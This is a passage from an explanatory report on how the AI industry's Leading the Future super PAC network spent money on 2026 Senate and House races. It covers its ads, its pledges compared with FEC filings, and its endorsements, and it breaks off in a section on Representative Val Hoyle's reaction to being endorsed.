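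The network does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly. It did not respond when The Intercept asked for comment in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's findings. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) gives no outcome. The FEC keeps open cases confidential, so the lack of news is weak evidence of how the case is going.

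The network kept paying for its ads in the same way after the complaint. American Mission still named Summit Ridge as its payee in a filing on 25 July. By late October, the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, about three times the amount in the complaint.

### What the ads say

American Mission's television ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House in Texas, called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". The ad did not mention AI, and the closest it came was citing his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 airing it. The Texas Tribune reported that the committee accounted for nearly half of all advertising on Gober's behalf in the primary, which he won.

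Gober was a natural choice for the network because he had been chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC and his campaign website promised to "champion smart investments in American AI infrastructure". Voters could find his views on AI on that website, but the ad was about his loyalty to Trump.

In Utah, meanwhile, Think Big was telling Democrats they could trust Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". The same donors paid for both messages. Koltai, who studied more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, found this pattern in both AI networks. Public First's super PACs also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Their ads often left out AI too, so its absence from an ad is weak evidence of which side paid for it.

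The ads avoid AI mainly because it is unpopular. Polls found distrust of it in both parties, and many voters did not want data centres near their homes. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen, who said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". An ad praising a candidate as friendly to AI companies might well have lost her votes.

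The network can also get what it wants from an election without persuading voters about AI. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes its strategy as electing "kindred spirits", candidates who already agree with it. If Gober supports the kind of federal law the network wants, an ad about his loyalty to Trump is as useful to it as one about preemption, and is probably far more effective in a Republican primary. American Mission's ad for another Texas Republican, Jessica Steinmann, went only slightly further, promising to "promote and advance American innovation".

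Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which studies money in politics, told The Texas Tribune that candidates typically notice who spends on their behalf, and that members of Congress may become afraid to anger an industry that spends heavily. An ad can therefore help the industry get lawmakers' attention even if viewers never learn that the ad is connected to AI.

The network talks about AI most openly through its nonprofit, Build American AI. The group has paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry, according to a Wired report cited by Campaign Legal Center. A nonprofit can also run "issue ads" about a candidate's record on AI. According to NOTUS, if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", it only has to file an annual tax return showing the total it raised. Build American AI's donors are therefore the hardest in the network to identify.

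## The Senate races in Louisiana, Montana, Oklahoma and Kentucky

In late May 2026, Leading the Future pledged $2 million to help three Republicans reach the Senate: Julia Letlow in Louisiana, Kurt Alme in Montana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. It promised to spend $1.5 million of that immediately, but did not announce how it would divide the money among the three states. Separately, it announced $750,000 for Andy Barr, the Republican running in Kentucky.

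President Trump had endorsed all four candidates. Letlow, Hern and Barr were members of the House, and Alme had been the US attorney for Montana, the state's chief federal prosecutor.

The group told Fox News that it would pay for television, streaming, direct mail and text messages "to ensure our candidates are defined early". To political consultants, defining a candidate means giving voters a first impression before an opponent does. The group's strategist Zac Moffatt said it wanted to "cultivate a deep bench of pro-innovation leaders in Congress". The announcement praised the AI record of Jay Obernolte, whom the group was supporting for the House, but cited nothing the three Senate candidates had done on AI.

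By November the network had reported spending about $1.9 million on the three, roughly the total it had promised. But it spent the money much more slowly than promised, and reported nothing for Alme until after he had won his primary.

### Letlow in Louisiana

Letlow was close to the nomination before the network spent anything on her. In the first round of the primary on 16 May, she took 44.9 per cent of the vote, ahead of state treasurer John Fleming with 28.3 per cent and sitting senator Bill Cassidy with 24.7 per cent. If the same people voted again in the runoff on 27 June, she could win by adding about one in five of Cassidy's supporters.

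Those supporters had no obvious candidate left. Cassidy had voted to convict Trump at his 2021 impeachment trial, and both Letlow and Fleming were running as Trump loyalists. Fleming had worked in Trump's first administration, and his ads described him as MAGA "long before it was cool". But Trump had endorsed Letlow in January, before she entered the race. *U.S. Rep. Julia Letlow, endorsed by Trump, wins the GOP primary* (Beaumont and Brook, 2026) quotes a Letlow supporter who knew little about her as saying, "I always vote whatever Trump wants."

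Within a week of the first round, Republican senators from Montana, Alabama, Indiana, Ohio and Florida had endorsed her, according to Semafor's *Five Republican senators back Letlow in bid to sew up Louisiana runoff*. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, also supported her.

The two campaigns each spent roughly $1 million on advertising between the first round and the runoff, and a super PAC supporting Letlow spent $4.1 million.

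American Mission, the network's committee for Republicans, started spending on Letlow late. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker run by opponents of AI money in politics but based on official filings, lists the committee's first spending on her under 17 June. Transformer's *LA Senate* gives the exact sum, $467,138. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* (2026) adds $111,136 on 18 June and $88,913 on 25 June, two days before the vote. In total, American Mission spent $667,187 on the runoff, about a sixth of what the larger super PAC spent.

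The candidates argued mostly about loyalty to Trump, diversity programmes and the underground storage of carbon dioxide. AI came up for a reason unrelated to Leading the Future. In June Fleming reposted an AI-generated video in which a fake Letlow said she had supported diversity programmes because she "didn't know any better". The video also referred to her husband, Luke, who died of complications from COVID-19 after winning a seat in Congress in 2020. Letlow called sharing the video "disgraceful and indefensible". Fleming said he had not made it.

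Many states have passed laws against deceptive AI videos of candidates. In 2025, Letlow voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a much larger bill. The moratorium would probably have stopped states from enforcing the deceptive-video laws written specifically for AI. The override in the draft bill of June 2026 covered only laws on developing AI models, so it probably would not have affected them. Letlow was herself the target of a fake video, so she might care about that difference.

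Letlow won the runoff and became the favourite for November in a state Trump had carried by 22 points in 2024. She beat her Democratic opponent, Jamie Davis, a crop farmer from the north-east of the state, but *Julia Letlow narrowly wins Louisiana U.S. Senate seat* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that the race had become tighter than expected. *Closer than you think* (Gallinaro, 2026) reported the next morning that her margin was under 26,000 votes.

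American Mission kept spending on Letlow after the runoff. Citation Needed counts $1,523,384 for her over the whole campaign from American Mission and Fellowship PAC, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fellowship PAC's share was $350,000 after the runoff. If it spent nothing more on her, American Mission spent about $1.17 million in total, including roughly $506,000 on the general election.

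### Alme in Montana

Alme had an easy primary because Senator Steve Daines withdrew minutes before the filing deadline on 9 March, too late for other ambitious Republicans to enter. Daines endorsed Alme, who had resigned as US attorney to run. Cook Political Report's *Montana Senate* (2026) called the change a "last minute switcheroo" that left Alme without a major challenger in his own party.

Daines later explained that he had waited to leave the race because a prominent Democrat, such as former Montana senator Jon Tester, might have entered if he had left earlier. Michigan Public's *A Montana senator declines re-election run, opening door for an independent candidate* (2026) notes that his announcement came a day after Seth Bodnar, an independent, formally began collecting signatures to get on the ballot.

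Trump knew about the arrangement and approved of it. He wrote in a post that if Alme had not been so talented, "Steve would have remained exactly where he is". NTD's *Kurt Alme Wins GOP Senate Primary in Montana* quotes the post, in which Trump also gave Alme his "Complete and Total Endorsement" based on Daines's recommendation.

On 2 June Alme beat two little-known opponents, Charles Walking Child and Lee Calhoun, with around 77 per cent of the early count. According to Hansen and Drew (2026), the Associated Press called the race at 8:23 that evening, before it called any of Montana's other contested federal primaries.

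The general election was less certain. Everett (2026) reported in *Why groups are spending big in Montana's Democratic Senate primary* that on the eve of the primary both parties saw the race as a contest between Alme and Bodnar. Bodnar's chances depended partly on whether a Democrat would split the vote against Alme, so outside groups spent more than $5 million on the Democratic primary, trying to choose a nominee whom neither side expected to win in November.

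Alani Bankhead, who won that primary, refused to drop out. The group that had spent millions on her then withdrew its support, saying a Democrat had no viable path to victory. By then Bodnar had raised more than $2.1 million and Alme nearly $1.2 million, but each had more than $900,000 left. Most polls had Alme ahead, according to *Bankhead-Supporting PAC Backs Out of Montana, Citing Lack of ‘Viable Path’* (Thomas, 2026).

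American Mission's first reported spending on Alme, about $286,000, appears in the tracker on 19 June, 17 days after the primary. That was about a quarter of what his own campaign had raised. Before the primary, the committee had spent its Montana money on a House race in the west of the state, where it had put $877,000 into another Republican's race by 25 May.

If the network did wait until Alme had the nomination, it chose the better moment, because he hardly needed help against Walking Child and Calhoun, while Bodnar was a well-funded opponent. But waiting did not fit the network's promise to define its candidates early, and a Montana Free Press poll before the primary had found that voters knew little about any of the candidates.

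Alme was a prosecutor and had no voting record on AI. NTD's list of the issues he ran on includes the cost of living, the federal budget, border security, gun rights, veterans, farming and public lands, but not AI. Leading the Future presumably had some reason beyond Trump's recommendation to think he was friendly, but it did not publish one.

Alme won the Montana race in November. KPAX's *Republican Kurt Alme wins Montana US Senate race* (2026) described it as a four-way race with many twists and turns.

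### Hern in Oklahoma

Kevin Hern was running for the seat of Markwayne Mullin, who had left the Senate to become Trump's homeland security secretary. Trump had endorsed Hern, who was the frontrunner in the Republican primary on 16 June. Hern was well known to conservatives in Washington as a former chair of the Republican Study Committee, a large caucus of conservative House members.

Public First, Leading the Future's rival, was the first AI network to spend money on him. Its Republican arm, Defending Our Values, reported spending $808,341 on 11 and 12 May, nearly all of it on a single purchase of television time. American Mission's first ads in Oklahoma appeared on 9 June, a week before the vote.

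American Mission reported spending $220,616.55 on the primary, all of it in its filing of 10 June. Transformer's *OK Senate Primary* lists $252,902 from American Mission, but the committee spent that money after the primary. Citation Needed dates a payment of almost exactly that amount to 2 July and assigns it to the general election. Transformer's *OK Senate* supports this dating, because its total of $473,518 for the whole campaign equals the primary spending plus the later payment.

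Hern won the primary. The cryptocurrency industry had also supported him, with $735,613 from Defend American Jobs, part of the Fairshake network, and $300,000 from Fellowship PAC. Citation Needed's *Oklahoma* puts the total from the four committees at $2,317,471. American Mission provided only about a fifth of that, including its July payment.

### Barr in Kentucky

Andy Barr's race was the most expensive of the four primaries, and most of the network's money for it came before the events of May. Barr was competing with Daniel Cameron, a former state attorney general, and Nate Morris, a businessman, for the Republican nomination to succeed the retiring Mitch McConnell. By 11 March, one super PAC supporting Barr had spent $7.5 million, much of it attacking Morris, according to *Republican spending rises in Kentucky Senate race* (Everett, 2026).

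American Mission did most of its spending on Barr in the last two weeks before the vote. On 6 May the tracker recorded $363,000 for two rounds of printing and postage, and on 11 May another $133,000 for text messages and other advertising, which brought the total to about $676,000. By then Trump had endorsed Barr. On 19 May Barr beat Cameron by 64 per cent to 28.

Three days later, Axios reported that the group would keep spending on him until November. But American Mission had already spent 90 per cent of the announced $750,000. That left about $74,000 for more than five months of campaigning, unless the group increased the sum.

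In a count made between the primary and the November vote, Citation Needed reports that American Mission spent $676,368, all of it in the primary, and that crypto super PACs spent $7,798,735 in support of Barr. The AI network therefore spent less than a tenth as much on him as the crypto industry did. Andreessen Horowitz has funded both industries' committees, so Barr may have had reason to be grateful to the firm whether or not he thought much about AI.

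### How the pledge compares with the filings

American Mission had reported less than half of the $2 million by the time the three candidates secured their nominations, and it reported most of the rest later.

| Candidate | Announced | Reported for the primary or runoff | Reported afterwards | Total reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Letlow | Share not announced | $667,187 | About $506,000 | About $1.17 million |
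| Alme | Share not announced | $0 | About $286,000 | About $286,000 |
| Hern | Share not announced | $220,617 | $252,901 | $473,518 |
| **The three together** | **$2 million** | **$887,804** | **About $1.05 million** | **About $1.93 million** |
| Barr | $750,000 | $676,368 | $0 | $676,368 |

The total for the three is an estimate. If Fellowship PAC increased its own spending on Letlow after the runoff, American Mission's share would be smaller. But the figure for Alme dates from June, and American Mission may have spent more on him before November. About $67,000 more would have brought the total to $2 million.

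The promise to spend $1.5 million immediately was less well kept. American Mission's first ads for any of the three appeared on 9 June, at least two weeks after the pledge. Its reported spending on them did not reach $1.43 million until 2 July, about six weeks after the pledge, and by then all three had won their nominations.

Late reporting explains very little of this delay. The 24-hour reporting rule already applied in Montana when the group made its pledge. If American Mission had run ads for Alme before 2 June, it should have reported them by 3 June. The tracker's first report of spending on him came more than two weeks later.

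The tracker may have been slow to record spending. Its 17 June entry covers several days of filings, so Letlow's first ads may have appeared a few days earlier. But it recorded American Mission's spending on the Montana House race on 25 May and on Hern on 11 June, the day after the committee filed its report, so it is unlikely to have missed a large payment for Alme for more than two weeks. American Mission could also have broken the rules by filing late, but there is no sign that it did, and the simpler explanation is that it had not yet started advertising.

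A delay between paying for ads and running them could explain more, since the group could have committed $1.5 million in May for ads that ran, and became reportable, only in June and July. The filings don't support this for Hern, because American Mission dated the two payments in his case to 5 and 8 June. Even those dates show only when it paid or placed an order with Summit Ridge, not when Summit Ridge booked the airtime. The arrangement that Campaign Legal Center complained about therefore makes the word "immediately" almost impossible to check.

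Some of the promised money may also have gone to expenses not included in these rapid reports, such as polling or Build American AI's issue ads. But the group had promised television, mail and text messages, which a super PAC has to report quickly when it uses them to support a candidate.

"Immediately" most likely meant that the group had set the money aside and would spend it when it was useful, which is a sensible way to run a campaign fund, particularly in Montana. The announcement was also useful in itself, because it let the group tell three probable senators that help was coming, several weeks before it had to pay for much of it.

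### Why both AI networks supported Hern

Hern's donors are a poor guide to his views on AI. Support from American Mission suggests that he wants light regulation and a federal law overriding the states. But Defending Our Values, whose support would suggest that he wants strong safeguards, spent more than three and a half times as much on him in the primary. At the time, the two networks were spending millions against each other in New York over Alex Bores.

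Public First's activity in Florida offers one explanation. It has been spending to "neutralize or counteract" its rival's influence, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026). In February, Leading the Future announced $5 million for Byron Donalds's campaign for governor, and Public First Action began spending to support him in mid-July. Donalds was likely to win, so attacking him would have been risky. By supporting him, Public First could hope he would not feel indebted only to Leading the Future.

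The order of events was different in Oklahoma, where Defending Our Values reported its spending on Hern at least eight days before Leading the Future's pledge became public. Defending Our Values may have expected its rival to support him, but it was not responding to an announcement. Leading the Future may have been counteracting that spending, although it had its own reasons to want an ally in the Senate and could easily have chosen Hern anyway.

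The simplest explanation is that both networks wanted a good relationship with a likely senator. Lobbyists can expect at least a polite hearing from a senator their employers helped in the primary. Hern was the frontrunner and had Trump's endorsement, so backing him carried little risk of wasting the money or making an enemy of the eventual winner. That would also explain the crypto industry's support.

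Hern's views on AI may also have been acceptable to both networks, since both say they could accept a federal law that combined preemption with safety standards. A candidate who told them he favoured "a national framework that keeps Americans safe" would have satisfied both while committing himself to very little. He would face their disagreement again when he had to vote on a particular bill.

The two networks' spending is still some evidence of Hern's views. Neither would knowingly pay to elect a committed opponent, so American Mission's support makes it less likely that he is determined to protect state AI laws, and Defending Our Values' support makes it less likely that he opposes all regulation. He could still hold a wide range of positions between those two. His votes and the bills he sponsors will be much better evidence than the spending.

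Hern also had no say in the spending, because he could refuse a cheque from Public First but not a super PAC's advertising. The two networks together bought $1.28 million of advertising for him. All of it supported his election, but the two networks' spending partly cancelled out as a way of influencing him.

### Why support House members who seek Senate seats

Letlow, Hern and Barr were also among the ten House Republicans that Leading the Future endorsed on 22 May. Sitting members should be safer to support than newcomers because they have voting records and staff whom lobbyists already know, though the records of these three offered less on AI than one might expect.

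All three voted for the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, but this is weak evidence that they agreed with Leading the Future, because the moratorium was a short passage in Trump's enormous tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, with only two Republicans voting against it, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio. A Republican who liked the tax cuts and disliked the moratorium would almost certainly have voted for the bill too.

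At least one member, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium, and said afterwards that she would have opposed it if she had known. When the bill returned from the Senate in July without the moratorium, Letlow, Hern and Barr voted for it again. Their votes show that they were loyal to their party's main bill and that a moratorium did not deter them, but not that any of them would fight for one.

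Cassidy, Daines, Mullin and McConnell, the senators they hoped to replace, all voted to remove the moratorium in July 2025, as did every other senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina. The House members' votes make them look much friendlier to the industry than the senators, mainly because the two groups voted on different questions.

The stronger reason for helping House members move to the Senate is that preemption has failed there. A senator has one vote in 100 rather than one in 435. The Senate also does much of its business by unanimous consent, so a single member can slow a bill by objecting. A senator normally serves six years, so one elected in 2026 will still be there for several more attempts at a federal AI law, while a House member faces voters again in two.

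More reliable Republicans would have been most useful for a measure that needed only a simple majority, such as the 2025 budget bill. The Democrats' victory in November ruled out that approach for at least two years, so the most useful Republican senators will now be those willing to negotiate over safety rules. Letlow promised during her campaign to work in lockstep with Trump, who in September was dismissing the need for such rules.

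The network reported spending a total of about $2.6 million on the four candidates, less than a third of the $8.2 million it spent trying to keep Bores out of the House. Favourites are cheap to support because a donor can back a winner without having to change the result. But other donors can do the same, as they did for Hern and Barr, and a candidate with many generous supporters has less reason to listen to any one of them.

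When a House member runs for the Senate, their House seat opens up, which gives an industry the chance to gain two allies. In Louisiana, Fellowship PAC spent $350,000 for Letlow and another $250,000 on the race for the 5th district seat she was giving up. In Oklahoma, by contrast, American Mission's only reported spending was on Hern.

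## Ten House Republicans endorsed and two House primaries funded

On 22 May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed ten House Republicans. Breitbart, a right-wing news site, first published the names. Three, Andy Barr, Kevin Hern and Julia Letlow, were running for the Senate. The other seven were Steve Scalise, Brett Guthrie, Richard Hudson, French Hill, Julie Fedorchak, Michael Baumgartner and Lance Gooden. By early July the network had reported no spending on those seven.

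By contrast, the group announced funding for two other House races along with its Senate pledge. It committed $750,000 to primaries in California and Washington state and ended up spending more than that.

### What the ten could do with an AI bill

Most House bills go first to the committee responsible for their subject. The committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings and a vote. If the committee approves the bill, the majority party's leaders decide whether and when the full House will vote on it. A chair or leader who dislikes a bill can usually stop it by doing nothing. Ordinary members can only propose changes and vote.

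The ten held these posts in the 2025–2026 Congress, when Republicans controlled the House:

| Member | Post | Power over AI law | Network spending reported by 2 July |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Steve Scalise, Louisiana | Majority leader | Schedules votes of the full House | None |
| Brett Guthrie, Kentucky | Chair, Energy and Commerce | Can draft, advance or block a general AI bill | None |
| Richard Hudson, North Carolina | Chair, subcommittee on communications and technology | Holds early hearings on telecoms and broadband bills | None |
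| French Hill, Arkansas | Chair, Financial Services | Can draft, advance or block bills on AI in banking | None |
| Julie Fedorchak, North Dakota | Member, Energy and Commerce | Votes on and amends a general AI bill | None |
| Michael Baumgartner, Washington | Member, Judiciary | Votes on and amends bills on courts and copyright | None |
| Lance Gooden, Texas | Member, Judiciary | The same | None |
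| Andy Barr, Kentucky | Member, Financial Services | Votes on and amends bills on AI in banking | $676,368 |
| Kevin Hern, Oklahoma | Member, Ways and Means | Votes on and amends tax and trade bills | $473,518 |
| Julia Letlow, Louisiana | Member, Appropriations | Can seek conditions on federal funding | $667,187 |

The endorsements of Scalise and Guthrie mattered most because they were the two House members with the most power to bring a federal AI law to a vote or to prevent one. Scalise, as House Majority Leader, controlled the timetable. When Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft AI law in June, Scalise wanted to leave the subject to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which Guthrie chaired.

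Guthrie had already used his power as chair in the way the group would like. In May 2025 his committee wrote the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the House's budget bill. A chair has a large say in what his committee writes, so the provision is much better evidence of his views than his vote for the finished bill.

Baumgartner had far less power and an even clearer position. In September 2025, during his first year in Congress, he introduced the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, which would have frozen most state regulation of AI for five years but did not become law. Hill's main AI bill is narrower. It would let banks and other financial firms test AI products under a plan agreed with their regulator, which could waive some of its usual rules. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat whom the group had endorsed two weeks before it endorsed Hill, was one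 of Hill's partners on the bill.

Fedorchak regulated utilities in North Dakota before she entered Congress, and in 2025 she set up a working group of House Republicans on AI and energy. That work is more relevant to data centres and their electricity supply than to preemption, although her committee handles both. Hudson's subcommittee covers broadband, and in 2025 Senate Republicans tried to use broadband grants to stop states from regulating AI. Gooden's endorsement is the hardest of the ten to explain by his post. The Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee whose subjects include AI, but he did not control when it took up a bill.

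Several of these members also sat on the House Republican Steering Committee, which recommends members for committee seats. The House Republican Conference's *Steering Committee* lists two votes for Scalise and one each for Hudson, Letlow and the chair of the party's policy committee. One version of the list names Hern as policy chair and the other names Obernolte, who probably succeeded him. Either way, Republicans whom the group supported in May held five votes, one more than the speaker.

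### The twelve Republicans named in April

In April, the group had endorsed twelve other House Republicans, including August Pfluger of Texas, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, Brandon Gill of Texas, Brian Jack of Georgia and Riley Moore of West Virginia. The ten endorsements in May brought the total to 22, about a tenth of House Republicans.

Pfluger and Joyce both sit on Energy and Commerce, and Joyce is its vice chair. Leading the Future had also endorsed Guthrie, Hudson and Fedorchak, for a total of at least five members of the committee most likely to write a federal AI law. It was spending on the primary of another member, Obernolte, which brought the number it supported to at least six.

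Pfluger also chairs the Republican Study Committee, the conservative caucus that Hern used to lead. It had 190 members in October 2026 and was the largest caucus in Congress. Its chair can make a bill look acceptable to conservatives, although the caucus can't schedule a bill or force its members to vote together. The chair's backing would help a preemption bill, since some of the resistance in 2025 came from Republicans who did not want the federal government to override their states' laws.

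Gill, Jack and Moore had much less influence over legislation in 2026, but they may have long careers. The Washington Examiner's *Capitol's new crop* (2024) described them as incoming members who had Trump's endorsement and were already seeking leadership roles. Fedorchak and Baumgartner, on the May list, entered Congress at the same time. Both lists therefore included influential members as well as newcomers who might gain influence.

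The May list was more useful for getting a bill through Congress soon. It included the majority leader, two committee chairs and three candidates for the Senate, where preemption had failed. Its value depended heavily on Republicans keeping the House.

### Endorsements without spending

*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which covers filings up to 22 June, lists spending by American Mission on Barr, Letlow and Hern but none on the other seven. Citation Needed lists further spending on Letlow and Hern up to 2 July, but still none on the seven. By then, the network had spent about $1.8 million on the three Senate candidates, a little under a fifth of the $9.3 million that Citation Needed counted as its spending in support of Republicans.

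The other seven may have received help later. The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Build American AI could also have praised them in issue ads, which would not appear in these records. According to the tracker, Build American AI ran "paid awareness campaigns" for the state legislators the group endorsed.

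Even if the seven received only the endorsement, the group would still have gained something while spending almost nothing. It could tell other Republicans that it was on good terms with House leaders, which might make them more willing to listen. It could also improve its win rate by endorsing members who, like Scalise, were likely to keep their seats. A super PAC that endorses enough of them will win most of its races whether or not its advertising works, so its win rate is informative only for races that its candidates might have lost.

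The members gained less. A super PAC's endorsement brings few votes because hardly any voters have heard of the group. The endorsement does suggest that money may follow if a race becomes difficult, and the network still had $51.2 million in early July. A potential challenger who wanted to campaign for stricter AI laws would have to consider how much the network had just spent against Alex Bores in New York.

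Most of the seven probably did not need that protection, but Baumgartner might have found it useful. He took 48 per cent in Washington's August primary, according to the University of Washington's *How will the primary results affect Washington's congressional delegation* (2026), though a sitting member can fall below half in a top-two primary because others in his party are running.

Hudson had a different reason to value the network: he chaired the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), which works to elect House Republicans, so the network could please him by spending on his party's candidates. On 27 April the NRCC (2026) added Aaron Flint of Montana to a programme for its most promising candidates. American Mission was already advertising for Flint by then. Leading the Future had announced its support nearly three weeks before the NRCC did, so it was not just following Hudson's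 lead. But the spending gave Hudson more reason to be grateful than an endorsement in his own race did.

None of this obliged the members to do anything. An endorsed member can still vote against the group's preferred bill, and the group can respond only by withholding support next time. Scalise and Guthrie, though friendly to the group, could not supply a majority for a bill whose contents were still in dispute.

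### Obernolte in California's 23rd district

Of the ten, Jay Obernolte has done the most to write a federal AI law. He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company before entering politics. In 2024 he and Ted Lieu led the House's bipartisan task force on AI. His district is mostly in San Bernardino County, east of Los Angeles.

Leading the Future told Fox News that it supported him because it was important to back "proven legislative champions who have already demonstrated leadership on artificial intelligence".

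American Mission had reported spending $260,000 to support Obernolte by 25 May, eight days before California's primary on 2 June. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* wrongly says he had already got through a primary in March. Sitting members almost always finish in the top two, so the advertising probably helped the group's relationship with Obernolte more than it helped his chances.

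Obernolte and Trahan released their draft law in early June, within about two weeks of that spending. Although the timing looks suspicious, the group was more likely rewarding someone who already agreed with it, since Obernolte had been talking about a federal preemption bill since 2025 and two weeks is very little time to write one. Other House members could see the reward, and one deciding whether to work on an AI bill might reasonably conclude that the industry would reward that work.

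The spending is weaker evidence that the group liked the draft itself. American Mission paid for the ads before the draft was public, and the draft included requirements that some AI companies might have preferred to avoid, such as independent audits. The group knew that Obernolte favoured a national standard but may not have known how much he would concede to Democrats to get one.

### McKinney in Washington's 4th district

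Most of the House money went to an open seat in central Washington, where Dan Newhouse, one of the few Republicans who had voted to impeach Trump, was retiring. The group backed Amanda McKinney, a county commissioner from Yakima. Fox News called her Angela and also got Newhouse's first name wrong, but her campaign's filing with the FEC (2026) lists her as Amanda.

McKinney faced ten opponents in the 4 August primary, but she had Trump's endorsement and the most money. The Spokesman-Review's *McKinney dominates fundraising, spending in central WA House race* (2026) reported that she had raised $981,000 by 15 July. Her nearest Republican rival, Jerrod Sessler, had raised about $605,000, and John Duresky, the only Democrat, had raised $179,000.

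On 9 June, eight weeks before the primary, American Mission reported spending about $564,000 to support McKinney. In this race the group did start early, as it had promised to do in the Senate races. Defend American Jobs, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC, started spending later and had spent $441,577 on her by 22 July, according to its FEC report. Before the primary, the two committees together spent slightly more on McKinney than her campaign had raised by mid-July.

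News From The States reported that McKinney led on election night with 34.9 per cent, ahead of Duresky with 30.8 per cent and Sessler with 14.3. Duresky was less of a threat than his share suggests, because he had the Democratic vote to himself while several Republicans split theirs, and the district usually elects a Republican. McKinney mainly needed to beat the other Republicans, and she took more than twice Sessler's share.

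By October, American Mission's total for McKinney had risen to $779,341, according to *Big AI Is Trying To Buy An Open Washington Congressional Seat* (Krieg, 2026). Krieg, who strongly opposes the network, thinks the advertising probably helped her stand out in a crowded primary. That is plausible, but Trump's endorsement would have had the same effect, and the two are hard to separate.

McKinney's opinions on AI were easier to find than those of the group's Senate candidates. The AI section of her website said that the United States must lead in AI and that she "opposes heavy-handed regulation that stifles innovation". She sounded more cautious at a candidate forum, where Krieg quotes her as wanting states and local governments to make sure that local communities "have the final say".

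The two statements may be compatible. Central Washington has cheap hydroelectric power and plenty of land, and Krieg cites a report that the region's data centre capacity doubled in a year. If McKinney meant that residents should decide where data centres go, her position was close to the White House's plan, which would leave that decision to the states. If she meant that communities should have the final say on AI in general, the group had spent heavily on someone who disagreed with it. The first reading fits her website much better.

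McKinney won in November, but by a modest margin for such a Republican district. 94.5 KATS's *Did Your Region Vote for McKinney or Duresky* (2026) put her at 54 per cent in the count of 5 November and described her as heading to Congress. Newhouse had won more than 66 per cent against Democrats in 2020 and 2022. McKinney led by only 466 votes out of more than 45,000 in Yakima County, where she was a commissioner.

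The county results give little evidence that data centres caused her smaller margin. Voters in Grant County, which contains the large cluster of data centres around Quincy, favoured her by almost two to one. The county is also very conservative, so this doesn't show that its voters like data centres. The national swing to the Democrats is a simpler explanation.

American Mission had announced $750,000 for the two House primaries and reported spending about $824,000 before the votes, with $260,000 for Obernolte and $564,000 for McKinney. Its later spending on McKinney brought the total for both campaigns to at least $1.04 million.

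McKinney, a new candidate in a crowded race, received about three times as much as Obernolte, an established member with a record on AI. That difference makes sense if the group wanted to affect who won. She will have less influence over AI law than he has had, at least at first, because she will enter the House as a junior member of the minority.

### What the Democratic victory did to the slate

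Democrats will take control of the House in January 2027 and choose the majority leader and every committee chair. Scalise, Guthrie, Hudson and Hill will then lose the posts that made them useful to the AI industry. They hold those posts until then, so as of early December Scalise could still schedule a vote on an AI bill if one had enough support.

Guthrie and Hill could remain the senior Republicans on their committees. They could then question witnesses, propose amendments and negotiate with the new chairs, but not decide which bills get a vote. They would also struggle to block bills, because the House has no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule and a united majority can pass what it wants. Republicans could force a vote on their own bill only by collecting signatures from a majority of the House, which would require some Democrats to sign.

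Besides losing control of the timetable, Scalise lost the race to lead the House Republicans to Jim Jordan of Ohio, the conservative site RedState reported on 10 November in a headline above Noble (2026), *New America First Org Taking the First Step*. Scalise kept his seat in Congress, but his party chose a leader who was not on the group's May list.

Letlow's victory in Louisiana matters more to the group after the change of control in the House. Her vote could help an AI bill reach 60 votes in the Senate, whereas a House Republican's vote will matter only when Democrats are divided. Some of the April slate will also return. White's *Election results* recorded Joyce's victory in Pennsylvania on election night, but Joyce and any other House Republicans the group endorsed will be in the minority.

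Obernolte's work may survive the change in House control better than the Republican chairs' influence, because he wrote both of his 2026 AI bills with Trahan, who could reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in a Democratic House. The group's endorsements of Democrats had looked like the less important half of its House campaign in May, but they now account for more of its potential allies in the majority.

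## Val Hoyle's changing response to her endorsement

Support from Leading the Future was riskier for a Democrat than for a Republican, and Val Hoyle's office struggled to decide what to say about it. Hoyle, a former state labour commissioner, represents Oregon's 4th district, which includes Eugene, Corvallis and the southern coast. In May 2026 she was seeking a third term. Within a week of the endorsement, her office first said she had never asked for it, then defended it.

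### From the endorsement to the revised statements

On Friday 8 May, Axios reported that Leading the Future was endorsing Hoyle, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. On the same day, 11 days before Hoyle's primary, Think Big, the network's super PAC for Democratic races, reported spending $275,556 to support her.

Nearly everything known about Hoyle's reaction comes from Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*, published the following week. When Transformer first asked her about the endorsement, Hoyle replied that "AI must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people". She said she was all for innovation, "but not at the cost of people's well-being". Her spokesperson, Edward Walrod, said she had not sought the endorsement and had learned of it only when Leading the Future announced it. He also said she did not actively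 seek support from "groups that do not advance the common good".

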